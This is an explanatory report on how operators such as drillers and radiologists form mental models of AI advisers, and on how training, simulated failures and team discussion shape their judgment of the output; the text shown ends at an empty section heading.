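# How operators form mental models of AI systems, and how much they need to understand to judge the output

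## What an operator's mental model of an AI system contains

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which the person uses to explain and predict it. People form mental models of cars, thermostats and colleagues, and operators form them of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which here means software that has learned patterns from data and produces a prediction, a recommendation or an alarm. An operator is anyone who uses an AI system's output to run a process or treat a case and who can accept, check or reject that output. This includes people who run drilling rigs, control rooms and aircraft, as well as a doctor who is given a computed risk score. Few operators helped build the software they use. How much they need to know about its inner workings determines what their training has to cover.

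### A kick warning on a drilling rig

A well under construction is full of drilling mud, a heavy fluid whose weight holds back the oil, gas and water in the rock. If the pressure in the well drops below the pressure in the rock, those fluids flow in, which drillers call a kick. The incoming fluid is lighter than the mud it displaces, so the pressure drops further and the kick can accelerate. Fraser, Lindley and colleagues (2014), in *Early Kick Detection Methods and Technologies*, warn that an undetected kick can become dangerous within minutes. A kick that gets out of control is called a blowout. To prevent one, the crew shuts in the well, which means closing it off at the top.

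Nobody sees the kick itself. The driller infers it from numbers and trend lines. On the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when it blew out in 2010, the driller had three data screens, a screen of live video and a window onto the rig floor, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* of the US national commission on the disaster. That report and *Technological Transformation and Recent Advances in Early Kick Detection During Drilling Operations* (2026), a review of detection methods, give the main signs of a kick and the other things that can produce them:

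| Sign | What a kick does to it | What else can do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of mud in the surface tanks ("pits") | Raises it | Crew moving mud between tanks or adding chemicals; the roll of a floating rig |
| Flow out of the well, compared with flow in | Makes flow out the larger | Mud expanding as it warms; residual flow after the pumps stop; ballooning |
| Pressure in the drill pipe | Usually lowers it, sometimes raises it | A hole in the pipe or worn pump valves (lower); a clog (higher) |
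| Gas in the returning mud | Raises it | Gas that appears after the crew pulls pipe; recycled gas |

Ballooning is especially awkward because the well flows although nothing new has entered it. While the pumps run, their pressure forces mud into small fractures in the rock. When the pumps stop, the rock relaxes and the mud comes back up.

A conventional pit alarm sounds when the gain in pit volume crosses a fixed threshold, typically 10 to 20 barrels. An AI adviser in the driller's cabin would instead monitor pit volume, flow in and out, pipe pressure, gas, the speed and torque of the drill string, and the weight on the bit. It would compare the combined pattern of these readings with what it learned from earlier drilling data, and show the driller either a warning or nothing. A driller who relaxes because no warning appears is also relying on the system's output.

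Eleven people died at Macondo after the crew missed a kick. The Chief Counsel's team found that other work on the rig had masked some of the data, but the rest still showed clear anomalies, which the crew either did not detect or did not treat as signs of a kick. Four months earlier, on a North Sea rig belonging to the same contractor, Transocean, a crew shut in a well after gas had already entered the riser, the pipe that joins the well to the rig. That incident still required 11.2 days of additional work and cost more than 5 million pounds.

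A false alarm does much less immediate harm. The driller stops the pumps, watches whether the well still flows (a flow check) and drills on. But the harm accumulates over repeated false alarms. Fixed alarms in complex wells routinely have false alarm rates of 30 to 50 per cent, according to the 2026 review of kick detection, and crews often respond by widening the thresholds, which makes the alarms less sensitive to real kicks. Fraser and colleagues add that people can learn from repeated false alarms to ignore the alarm even when it is real.

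### What researchers mean by a mental model

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter, the psychologist Donald Norman wrote that people form a mental model of a system by using it, and keep changing the model until it gives workable results. The model need not be accurate, and Norman thought it usually was not. He had watched people do arithmetic on pocket calculators and found their understanding limited, incomplete and unstable. They mixed up the features of similar machines. Experienced users pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Some of them called such habits superstition, but Norman thought this one made sense, because a single rule that works on every calculator saves people from having to remember which ones need clearing.

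A driller who has seen the adviser give false warnings after a pump restart may form a rule such as "ignore it for five minutes after a restart". The rule could work well for years, but it would fail if a kick began during a restart.

Norman also said that a usable model must contain beliefs about the system, have parts that correspond to things the person can observe, and allow prediction. Observability matters a good deal with AI. The driller can see the adviser's inputs and warnings but none of the calculation between them, so a false belief about that calculation can survive for a long time with nothing on the screen to correct it.

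Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how engineers and psychologists used the term "mental model" and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They defined a mental model as what lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. They worried that the term might become just another word for knowledge, and conceded that their definition did not fully remove the problem. The definition does narrow the problem, because it includes what a driller expects the adviser to do when the pumps stop but excludes other things the driller may know, such as the name of the adviser's supplier.

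A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model also covers how the system works inside. These terms don't exactly match those of Rouse and Morris, who use "function" for how a system operates. With a functional model, the driller expects a warning when more mud comes out than goes in, and knows what to do about it. With a structural model, the driller can also trace how the software gets from the readings to the warning. Experiments have compared how well people perform with each.

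### What a general-level understanding includes

A general-level understanding is a functional model with the reliability and the limits filled in. For the driller it has five parts:

- The adviser's purpose, which is to warn early of a kick. It does not choose the response.
- Its inputs, including which sensors they come from and what those sensors cannot register. One of the two flow-out sensors on the Deepwater Horizon sat beyond the fork where the return line could send mud overboard, so it registered none of the mud that went that way.
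- What a warning means, and what the absence of one means.
- How reliable it usually is: how many of its warnings turn out to be kicks, and how many kicks it misses.
- The conditions in which it fails. Ballooning, pump restarts, mud transfers and wells unlike those in its training data are the likely ones.

An operator's mental model of an AI system does not include the algorithm, meaning the type of network, its numerical weights, the training procedure and the mathematics that turns readings into an alarm.

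The line is less clean than the list suggests. Kicks are rare, and the 2026 review puts normal operations at 99.9 per cent of historical drilling data, so some developers use autoencoders, networks that learn only from normal drilling. An autoencoder compresses the incoming readings and tries to rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar readings poorly, and a large enough mismatch with the original sets off the alarm. A warning from such a system means that the readings do not look like normal drilling. Other developers train a network on labelled examples of kicks, and a warning then means that the readings look like past kicks. A hole in the drill pipe could plausibly set off the first system and not the second. The driller needs to know which meaning applies. This is a fact about the method, but it fits in a sentence and needs no mathematics, and it is hard to state what a warning means if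 general-level understanding excludes all such facts.

### Three models instead of one

An operator may need more than a good mental model of the AI system. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) propose that a person who makes decisions with an AI system needs three distinct mental models.

The first component, the domain model, is the person's understanding of the task and of how the data relate to the real world. For the driller, this means knowing what pressures to expect at this depth, whether this formation balloons, and how long the flow on this rig takes to die away once the pumps stop. The second, the model of the AI's information processing, covers how the system turns inputs into recommendations and when those are reliable. Nearly everything in a general-level understanding belongs here. The third, complementarity awareness, is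 an understanding of where one's own abilities exceed the system's and where they fall short. The driller may know that a crewman has just opened a valve, which no sensor reports, while the adviser can follow a dozen traces at once through the last hour of a night shift. Complementarity awareness also includes knowing one's own weaknesses, such as a habit of explaining away small gains when tired.

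Holstein and Satzger illustrate the scheme with a factory engineer. An AI system flags an anomaly, and she recognises that it has reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise. She knows that the most likely cause is someone opening the windows in winter, which doesn't affect product quality, so she confidently and correctly overrides the alert.

The same reasoning can end badly. Before the Macondo blowout, the crew tested whether the well was sealed, and the drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch of pressure that should not have been there. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the explanation that a "bladder effect" had caused it. Everyone who later testified or spoke to the Chief Counsel's team about this effect agreed that it does not exist. No AI was involved, but the supervisors reasoned as the engineer did, using an explanation of the physical process to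 dismiss an awkward reading. The two cases differed in whether the explanation was true, and no amount of knowledge about a detector would have settled that.

Holstein and Satzger derived the proposal from existing theory and have not tested it. They accept that the three models overlap in practice, so it remains unclear whether people hold them separately in any measurable sense. The proposal is still useful as a checklist, because it shows how a driller could have all five parts of a general-level understanding and still misjudge a warning because they do not know the well.

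### Credible and correct

A warning is correct if formation fluid is entering the well, and credible if the driller, given what they know at the time, believes it enough to act on it. The driller judges credibility when deciding whether to act on an output, check it or reject it, and has to do so before anyone knows whether the output was correct.

The American Oil & Gas Reporter's *Kick warnings change when drilling horizontally in deep legacy formations* describes a careful driller whose pit alarm, set at 5 barrels, went off at about 10 p.m. He stopped the pumps, saw no flow, checked that nobody was moving mud, reset the alarm and drilled on. Around midnight the alarm went off again, with the pits now 10 barrels up. He waited 30 minutes and again saw no flow. His first decision was reasonable given the evidence he had, but by the second alarm, the rule that no flow means no kick could no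 longer explain the extra mud.

Drillers already judge which instruments they will act on without support from another. Fraser and colleagues call such an indicator "actionable". A flow-out sensor usually isn't actionable. A pit gain of about 10 barrels can be, although crews often run a flow check anyway. The trip tank, a small tank that can register a change of about a quarter of a barrel, is actionable too, but only while mud is not circulating. The driller has to decide how far to rely on the AI adviser in the same way.

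Headline accuracy is a poor guide to where a system makes mistakes. The 2026 review cites an autoencoder with 95 per cent diagnostic accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser is right about 95 per cent of intervals with a kick and 95 per cent of those without one, and that one interval in a thousand contains a kick. Out of 100,000 intervals, 100 contain kicks, and the adviser correctly warns of 95 of them. It also gives false warnings for 4,995 of the 99,900 normal intervals, so fewer than 2 in 100 warnings are correct.

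Checking every warning can still make sense, even though each one is probably wrong. At those rates, the crew would run about 54 flow checks for each genuine kick detected. At half an hour each, the checks would take 27 hours, compared with the 11.2 days lost to the North Sea incident. This comparison doesn't account for how 54 interruptions would affect the crew's patience. That is one reason drillers benefit from knowing the adviser's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

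### How researchers find out what a model contains

Norman distinguished the model in a person's head from the researcher's conception of that model. Researchers only have their own conception of it, which they form using various methods. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) lists interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting, and points out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what counts as a mental model. This makes results hard to compare across studies. Sanchez has also co-written a systematic review of 88 such studies.

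Three methods would suit the driller. A questionnaire, which asks for ratings or for answers about how the adviser behaves, is quick, but a rating scale can end up measuring only how well users feel they understand the system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define "explanation satisfaction" in this way and provide a scale for it. In a prediction task, the driller looks at recorded traces and says whether the adviser will warn. Hoffman and colleagues advise also asking for a confidence rating and the reasons, because a guess can be right by luck. In the third method, the driller explains the adviser aloud, either during the work or afterwards over a replay. This gives the richest material and takes the longest to analyse. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA,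 see promise in combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards.

It helps to assess a mental model in more than one way. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. They also cite 1984 work by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. A driller with a clean record may likewise hold a false model that has not yet led to a mistake on a well.

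The operator's own opinion of how well they understand the system is even weaker evidence. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken familiarity with a device, and perhaps the sight of its working parts, for an understanding of how it worked. A driller who uses an AI adviser every shift also becomes familiar with it, though it has no visible parts. Trying to explain how a system works helps correct the illusion, because it shows people what they can't explain. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a question that would be useful on a rig: can you imagine circumstances in which the system would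 give a wrong answer?

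## How training and hands-on use build the model

A driller who can describe when the kick adviser would be wrong may have learned this from other software, an instructor, practice, or an occasion when the adviser failed. Operators usually encounter these sources in roughly that order. Each adds to their mental model but can also entrench a wrong belief, because later experience corrects only the beliefs it happens to test.

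### Expectations before first use

A driller who had no part in developing the adviser still has expectations of it before using it. People base these on whatever seems similar, which can mislead them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. People see them compose poems and answer intricate questions, and reasonably but wrongly assume that they can also do simple arithmetic. Before any teaching, the study's 20 participants were right only 13 per cent of the time when anticipating such a model's failures on questions about global facts.

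Expectations also affect how much people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable attitude to AI. This makes a good first impression hard to change, because a driller who expects the adviser to be right runs fewer flow checks and so has fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

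General professional training may reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people from the US Military Academy were less prone to this bias than the general public, and attributes the difference partly to training. But the two groups presumably differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about what any particular course would do.

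### What an instructor can teach

Onboarding is the introduction and practice that a user gets before working with a system. Its content can vary a good deal. For the kick adviser, the main options would look something like this:

| Training content | Example for the kick adviser | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | The network rebuilds the readings as if drilling were normal, and a large mismatch sets off the warning | The wells and operations in which it fails |
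| What the system can and cannot do | It warns early of kicks but is unreliable just after a pump restart | What a failure looks like on the screens |
| Examples of successes and failures | Recorded traces of kicks it caught, kicks it missed and false warnings | How easily a busy driller overlooks a failure |
| Failures in a simulator | The adviser misses a kick while the driller is dealing with something else | Failures that the trainer did not think to include |

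Learning the mathematics behind an AI system is of limited use to operators. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) points out that an AI system learns its behaviour from data and does not directly express what its developers intended. The developers themselves have to test it to find out what it has learned. A driller who had mastered the mathematics would still need test results to know where the AI adviser fails.

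### Two tutorials for radiologists

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested the second option, with a few examples added. The participants were 20 physicians from seven Dutch hospitals: 16 radiologists, one nuclear radiologist and three residents. They checked CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, and reported the nodules they found, estimated the probability of malignancy and recommended a follow-up. They could revise their assessment after seeing the output of an AI system, which marked nodules, classed each as benign or malignant and gave a confidence level.

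The researchers crossed two tutorials with two displays, which made four groups of five. Both tutorials used three scans to explain the system's abilities and pitfalls, including false alarms and missed nodules. The "informative" tutorial only explained, while the "reflective" one also asked four questions and gave feedback on the answers. The "black box" display showed only the output, and the "explainable" display added each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. Two expert radiologists had annotated these features by hand, but the physicians believed that they came from the AI system.

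The researchers measured the physicians' mental models with 11 questions about what the system could and could not do, five on detecting nodules and six on predicting malignancy. Physicians answered "yes", "no" or "I do not know" and got a point for each correct answer. The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it, with no significant difference between the two tutorials. The physicians then assessed seven scans with the system and took the test again, and their scores did not change significantly.

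As expected, people did better on questions about the system's limits straight after a tutorial on those limits, but working through seven realistic cases afterwards brought no further measurable improvement. Ewals and colleagues describe no feedback on the right answers during those cases, which may explain the result. A physician who disagrees with the system and never learns the correct diagnosis cannot tell which of them was wrong.

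Trust, which the researchers measured with 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy", did not change significantly in the group as a whole, but it fell among the physicians who had the explainable display. Some of them had noticed that nodules with similar listed features received different malignancy predictions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the drop may have been appropriate, since the AI model may be inconsistent. However, the model had not produced the listed features, so it could instead have been responding to unlisted differences between the nodules. In that case, the explanation gave the physicians a false idea of what the predictions depended on.

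Neither the tutorial nor the display made a significant difference to how often physicians changed their assessments. Out of 140 assessments, they changed the number of nodules in 27, the probability of malignancy in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. The number with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed much more often, in 82 assessments, and rose in 75 of those.

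Every physician received a tutorial, so the study cannot show whether having one affects the use of advice. All seven scans also came from patients with cancer, which made the system's warnings look better than they would in ordinary practice. The display labelled a malignant prediction "high confidence" when the nodule's chance of being malignant was 38 per cent, and even after the tutorial, physicians said they found such figures hard to interpret. They also asked for more information about the data used to train and validate the model.

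### When a correct description reduces checking

A more accurate mental model does not always lead to better decisions. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) reports an experiment in which 80 online participants managed a simulated disaster-relief team. Each participant had to place food and a generator on a map of a storm-struck city, with one AI agent advising on the food and another on the generator. Both agents also condensed data on flooding and no-go areas into a summary map. Each agent's suggestions were right half the time.

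The experiment had four groups of 20. In two groups the agents always produced matching summary maps, and in the other two the maps could conflict. Within each pair, one group received an accurate description of how the agents handled the shared information and the other received none. This description was the "mental model" being tested.

The description made no significant difference to the quality of decisions when the maps matched. When the maps conflicted, people without the description made better decisions on average. They opened more of the underlying data and took longer to decide. People with the description reported less mental demand and effort and agreed with the agents more often, but they were not significantly better at accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

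The paper's abstract puts more weight on improvement over time. When the maps conflicted, the scores of people who had the description rose by about one point out of 100 per task over 12 tasks. The other group's scores rose by about half a point per task, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the first group learned faster, particularly because it started with lower scores.

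Narayanan and Feigh attribute the poor start to an "illusion of understanding". That would be close to the illusion of explanatory depth, except that the description these people had was true. It seems to have made them feel they could stop looking. A tutorial could have the same effect on a driller, who learns that the adviser is unreliable after pump restarts and then pays less attention to the raw traces at other times. The groups were small, the participants were not experts and few real systems are wrong half the time, so the result points to a possible risk rather than a general rule.

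### Practice with feedback

Practice lets operators connect a description with actual cases, though they may connect it with the wrong ones. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) asked 50 people to answer questions about Wikipedia passages or let an AI answer instead. The researchers had built the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each of nine practice examples, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two further examples for contrast, and wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the AI.

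Half of them, 25 people, wrote down the right lessons. Another 14 focused on the type of question or drew the topic too broadly or narrowly, for instance concluding that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The test that followed scored answers out of 100 by their overlap with the correct wording. People with the right lessons averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5. A comparison group that had no practice but could see the AI's answer before choosing it averaged 57.6. So a wrong lesson may have been worse than none, although the margins of error overlap. The test screen also showed people their own lessons beside every question, so those with a wrong lesson kept rereading it.

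Training can tell people directly when to rely on an AI. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) describes one such method. An algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI when they should not have, or ignored it when they should have relied on it, and a language model described each group in words. Trainees tried an example from a group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the group's description.

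The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Everyone in the experiment first read a card that gave the AI's input, its output, the source of its training data, its average accuracy and some of its weak spots. For example, the AI was 90 per cent accurate on images with more than five traffic lights, but only 62 per cent accurate on images with one to four. On paper, the card provided close to a general-level understanding. Yet people who had only the card were right 77.2 per cent of the time with the AI, no better than people working alone, who were right 78.5 per cent of the time. People who also had the lessons were right 82.6 per cent of the time. Practice with feedback does not seem to account for the gain by itself. Another group tried examples and learned whether they and the AI had been right, but read no descriptions. They were right 80.4 per cent of the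 time, not significantly better than people who had only the card. The descriptions may therefore have made the difference, although a different algorithm had chosen this group's examples. On a second task, multiple-choice exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5, the lessons made no difference.

Two years later, Stringham and colleagues reused the exam questions and lessons with 20 new people. They suspected that the original study had measured the wrong thing, because someone may know that the AI is weak on a subject and still be unable to answer the question. So they measured whether participants could anticipate the AI's failures, and 18 of the 20 did this better after the lessons. But in four subjects participants got worse. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64 to 12 per cent. Participants appear to have applied lessons to questions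 that the lessons did not clearly cover. The study had no untaught comparison group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the overall gain may have come from seeing the questions again.

Cabrera and colleagues avoided the problem of matching cases to lessons by showing short descriptions on the screen while people used the AI. A typical one read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They tested 225 people on identifying fake hotel reviews, satellite images and birds. People who had both the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people already got around 90 per cent right on their own. The overall gain over AI advice without descriptions was not significant on any of the three tasks.

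The effect of warnings varied by type of case. People could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's often mistaken answers, and recovered when a description warned them about the mistakes. With the fake reviews, a warning did not help on the reviews it was attached to, probably because people did not know whether to override the AI even when it was likely to be wrong. A driller who doubts a kick warning can check it independently by running a flow check, which makes a lesson about the adviser's weak spots more useful.

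Not every weakness is worth a lesson. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing. For any group of similar cases:

- Coverage is the number of errors in the group divided by all the system's errors.
- Error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones.

If pump restarts accounted for 30 of the adviser's 100 known errors, their coverage would be 0.3. If the adviser was right in 60 other restarts, the error ratio would be 30/60, or 0.5, meaning it was wrong one time in three. Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their threshold for teaching. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem passed this threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo and accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, only one type passed, and it accounted for 11.2 per cent. In this comparison at least, an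 instructor would have less to teach about the better system, because most of its remaining errors were scattered. Lessons can also go out of date when the supplier updates the system.

People may learn how often an AI tool fails more readily than which tasks it fails on. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and predict each time whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures had been on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

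The bids moved in the right direction, but not very far. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Some of the shortfall may reflect people's doubts about the instructions they had to write for the tool.

### Experiencing failures in a simulator

Telling trainees that a system can fail is much easier than arranging for it to fail in front of them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two while training 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The operator's problem was much the same as the driller's, although the aid was not a learning system. The researchers told all the students that the aid could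 fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the main session the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had learned from one real miss roughly what the second had learned from simulated ones, but on a rig that real miss would have been an undetected kick.

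The students did not apply the lesson to other kinds of failure. Those who had experienced misses looked at more data while the aid was silent, about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. By the same logic, a driller who only practises with false warnings will learn to question warnings but will go on assuming that no warning means no problem. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function.

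Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey followed this up with 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The aid gave half of the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 20.4 per cent followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had seen one. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which recovered only slowly while the aid worked correctly. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more of the relevant readings throughout, 97 per cent compared with 92, without taking significantly longer.

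The same paper proposes an explanation of how operators come to check less when a system runs smoothly. Each correct output raises their trust, so they check a little less, and when nothing bad happens, the lighter checking becomes a habit. This is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. Among students who saw no failures, trust rose at first, but checking did not measurably decline. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were also no more likely to follow the false one than students who had seen five. Two hours in a laboratory may be too short for the habit to form.

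Checking the readings also did not guarantee that students would catch a false diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Most of the five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in.

An influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of automation, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The experiments conflict with this less than they seem to, because exposure to failures reduced errors without eliminating them, and practice with a system that always works doesn't provide that exposure. The review also finds that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and training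 doesn't reduce a driller's workload.

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't show which kind of content is best. For the driller, it seems sensible to start with a short account of what the adviser can and cannot do, because this takes little effort and gives the driller names for the failures. Simulated failures have the best evidence for changing what people do when an alarm fails to sound, which is when a missed kick would cause harm.

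### Why rare failures are hard to learn from use

Surprises in real work can correct a mental model, as the second missed fault in the spacecraft experiment showed, but an operator may see many outputs before one occurs. If a system fails once in every 500 outputs on average, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* outputs is (1 − 1/500)^*n*. For 200 outputs, that is 0.998^200, or about 67 per cent, so about two out of three operators who have seen that many would not yet have seen the system fail.

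An operator has to see more than one failure to learn a pattern, and the chance of having seen two or more is only about 6 per cent. They would need to see about 1,500 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure.

A run of correct outputs is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the system failed once in 67 outputs, more than seven times as often, about 5 per cent of operators would still see 200 correct outputs in a row, and they could not tell from their own experience which of the two systems they were using.

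The calculation generously assumes that the operator notices every failure. If half of them pass unnoticed, the chance of noticing none in 200 outputs rises to about 82 per cent. Failures to warn are especially easy to overlook. A false kick warning leads to a flow check that exposes it, but when the adviser misses a small influx, the operator may mistake it for ballooning and never find out.

The adviser's errors are also probably not independent of each other. An adviser that handles ballooning poorly might work perfectly for months in wells that don't balloon, then fail several times in a week in one that does, and the driller would be most confident in it just as the conditions changed.

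A simulator can provide this experience in less time. The students in the spacecraft experiment encountered two misses in an hour of training. If a system fails once in 500 outputs, an operator would have to go through 1,000 outputs on average to encounter two failures. The trainer also needs to state the real failure rate, or trainees may think the system fails far more often than it does.

Operators can also learn from failures that happened to somebody else. If ten drillers have each seen 200 outputs, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them has seen a failure. On average, though, nearly seven of the ten will not have seen one, and will only know about it if a colleague tells them.

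## How team discussion spreads and corrects the model

A driller who hears that the kick adviser gave no warning during an influx on the night shift learns about a failure without experiencing it. Conversations like this make a crew's mental models more alike, which helps when the shared belief is true but can be dangerous when it is false.

### Shared mental models

A shared mental model is the part of their mental models that team members have in common. The psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed the idea in 1993 to study team training. As *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) summarises it, people who understand their task and each other's roles in similar ways can predict what their teammates will need and do. For example, an assistant driller about to move mud between tanks warns the driller first, because both know the driller is watching the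 pit volume and could mistake the change for a kick.

Studies of human teams have linked better shared mental models to better performance. What sharing means is less clear when one member of the team is an AI system. The 2022 review argues that the people and the AI must both model the team. A kick adviser that receives only sensor readings falls far short of this. If the assistant driller forgets to mention the mud transfer, a colleague might guess what is happening from the crew's plan for the night, but the adviser only detects a rising pit volume.

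In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) studied how to improve people's understanding of an AI adviser. Online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an AI "mission computer". In one phase the advice was right in only 60 per cent of scenarios, and it failed under a specific condition that nobody had told the participants about. Seeing the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle before the advice made participants better at telling where the AI went wrong. The AI's answers were scripted, though, so only the participants' understanding could change.

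Srivastava and colleagues note that few experiments have measured shared mental models between people and AI. Checking whether the human members of a crew agree about the adviser is easier. A supervisor could ask each of them separately in what situations the adviser fails. If their answers match, the crew shares a mental model, but that model could still be wrong.

### How talk changes one person's model

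According to the 2022 review, some researchers think mental models develop gradually with experience, while others think people keep a model until someone presents them with a replacement. If the second view is right, a colleague's story could change an operator's model when weeks of smooth use would not, because such stories usually include an explanation. The colleague might say, for example, that the adviser missed a kick on the last well because the flow sensor was clogged. But the listener never saw the traces, so they cannot tell whether the sensor was to blame.

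Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2014), in *Staying in the Zone*, interviewed 18 drilling staff and analysed 24 hours of crews handling problems in a well-control simulator. Discussions in the cabin, phone calls and handovers all contributed to the driller's picture of the well. Talking things over helped drillers focus and recognise warning signs, but it could also lead to groupthink and to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. Phone calls became a distraction as the workload rose, but they could also redirect a driller who had fixated on one reading or lost concentration during a monotonous task.

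At a shift handover, what a colleague says about the adviser matters as much as whether they mention it. "Three false warnings tonight, all after pump restarts" gives the next driller a pattern to test, while "The adviser's been playing up" lowers the driller's trust without indicating when to be careful.

A debriefing can include the outcome, which a handover often lacks. Once the crew knows whether a kick was real, it can go back over the traces and work out why the adviser was right or wrong. The 2022 review warns that asking people about their mental models can change those models; for example, asking how trustworthy an AI is may make an operator more sceptical. A supervisor who asks only about false warnings in debriefings may narrow the crew's attention, just as training that leaves out missed kicks does.

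Senior colleagues have a particular influence. The supervisors that Roberts and colleagues interviewed considered sharing experience with junior crew an important characteristic of an ideal driller. The paper also reports that many experienced workers are retiring and less experienced ones are moving up to replace them, so there may be less experience to pass on.

However, people do not always weigh advice well. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people discounted another person's suggestions too heavily or relied too much on poor ones. Seniority is a less reliable guide when an AI system is new, because a driller with 25 years' experience may have used the adviser for no longer than the trainee. The driller's opinion about whether this formation balloons deserves a lot of weight, but their opinion about how the adviser handles ballooning may rest on two or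 three incidents.

### Pooling rare failures

Discussion is most valuable when failures are rare. If an adviser fails once in 500 outputs, a driller who has seen 200 outputs has about a 6 per cent chance of having seen two or more failures. If ten such drillers pool their 2,000 outputs, the chance that the group has seen at least two failures is about 91 per cent. It falls to about 59 per cent if half of the failures go unnoticed or unmentioned.

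A discussion may not bring together the useful things that different people know. Psychologists have studied this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the facts that favour the best choice are scattered among the members of a team, and have found that teams often fail to combine them. On a rig, one driller may have seen the adviser miss a small influx during a mud transfer, and another may have seen the same thing months later, but each could reasonably treat it as a one-off.

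Stories also leave out the successes. A crew that hears about four failures but not the 1,996 correct outputs could easily conclude that the adviser is worse than it is. A simple log of each warning, each known miss and what turned out to be happening in the well would help with both problems.

### Groups and individuals with AI advice

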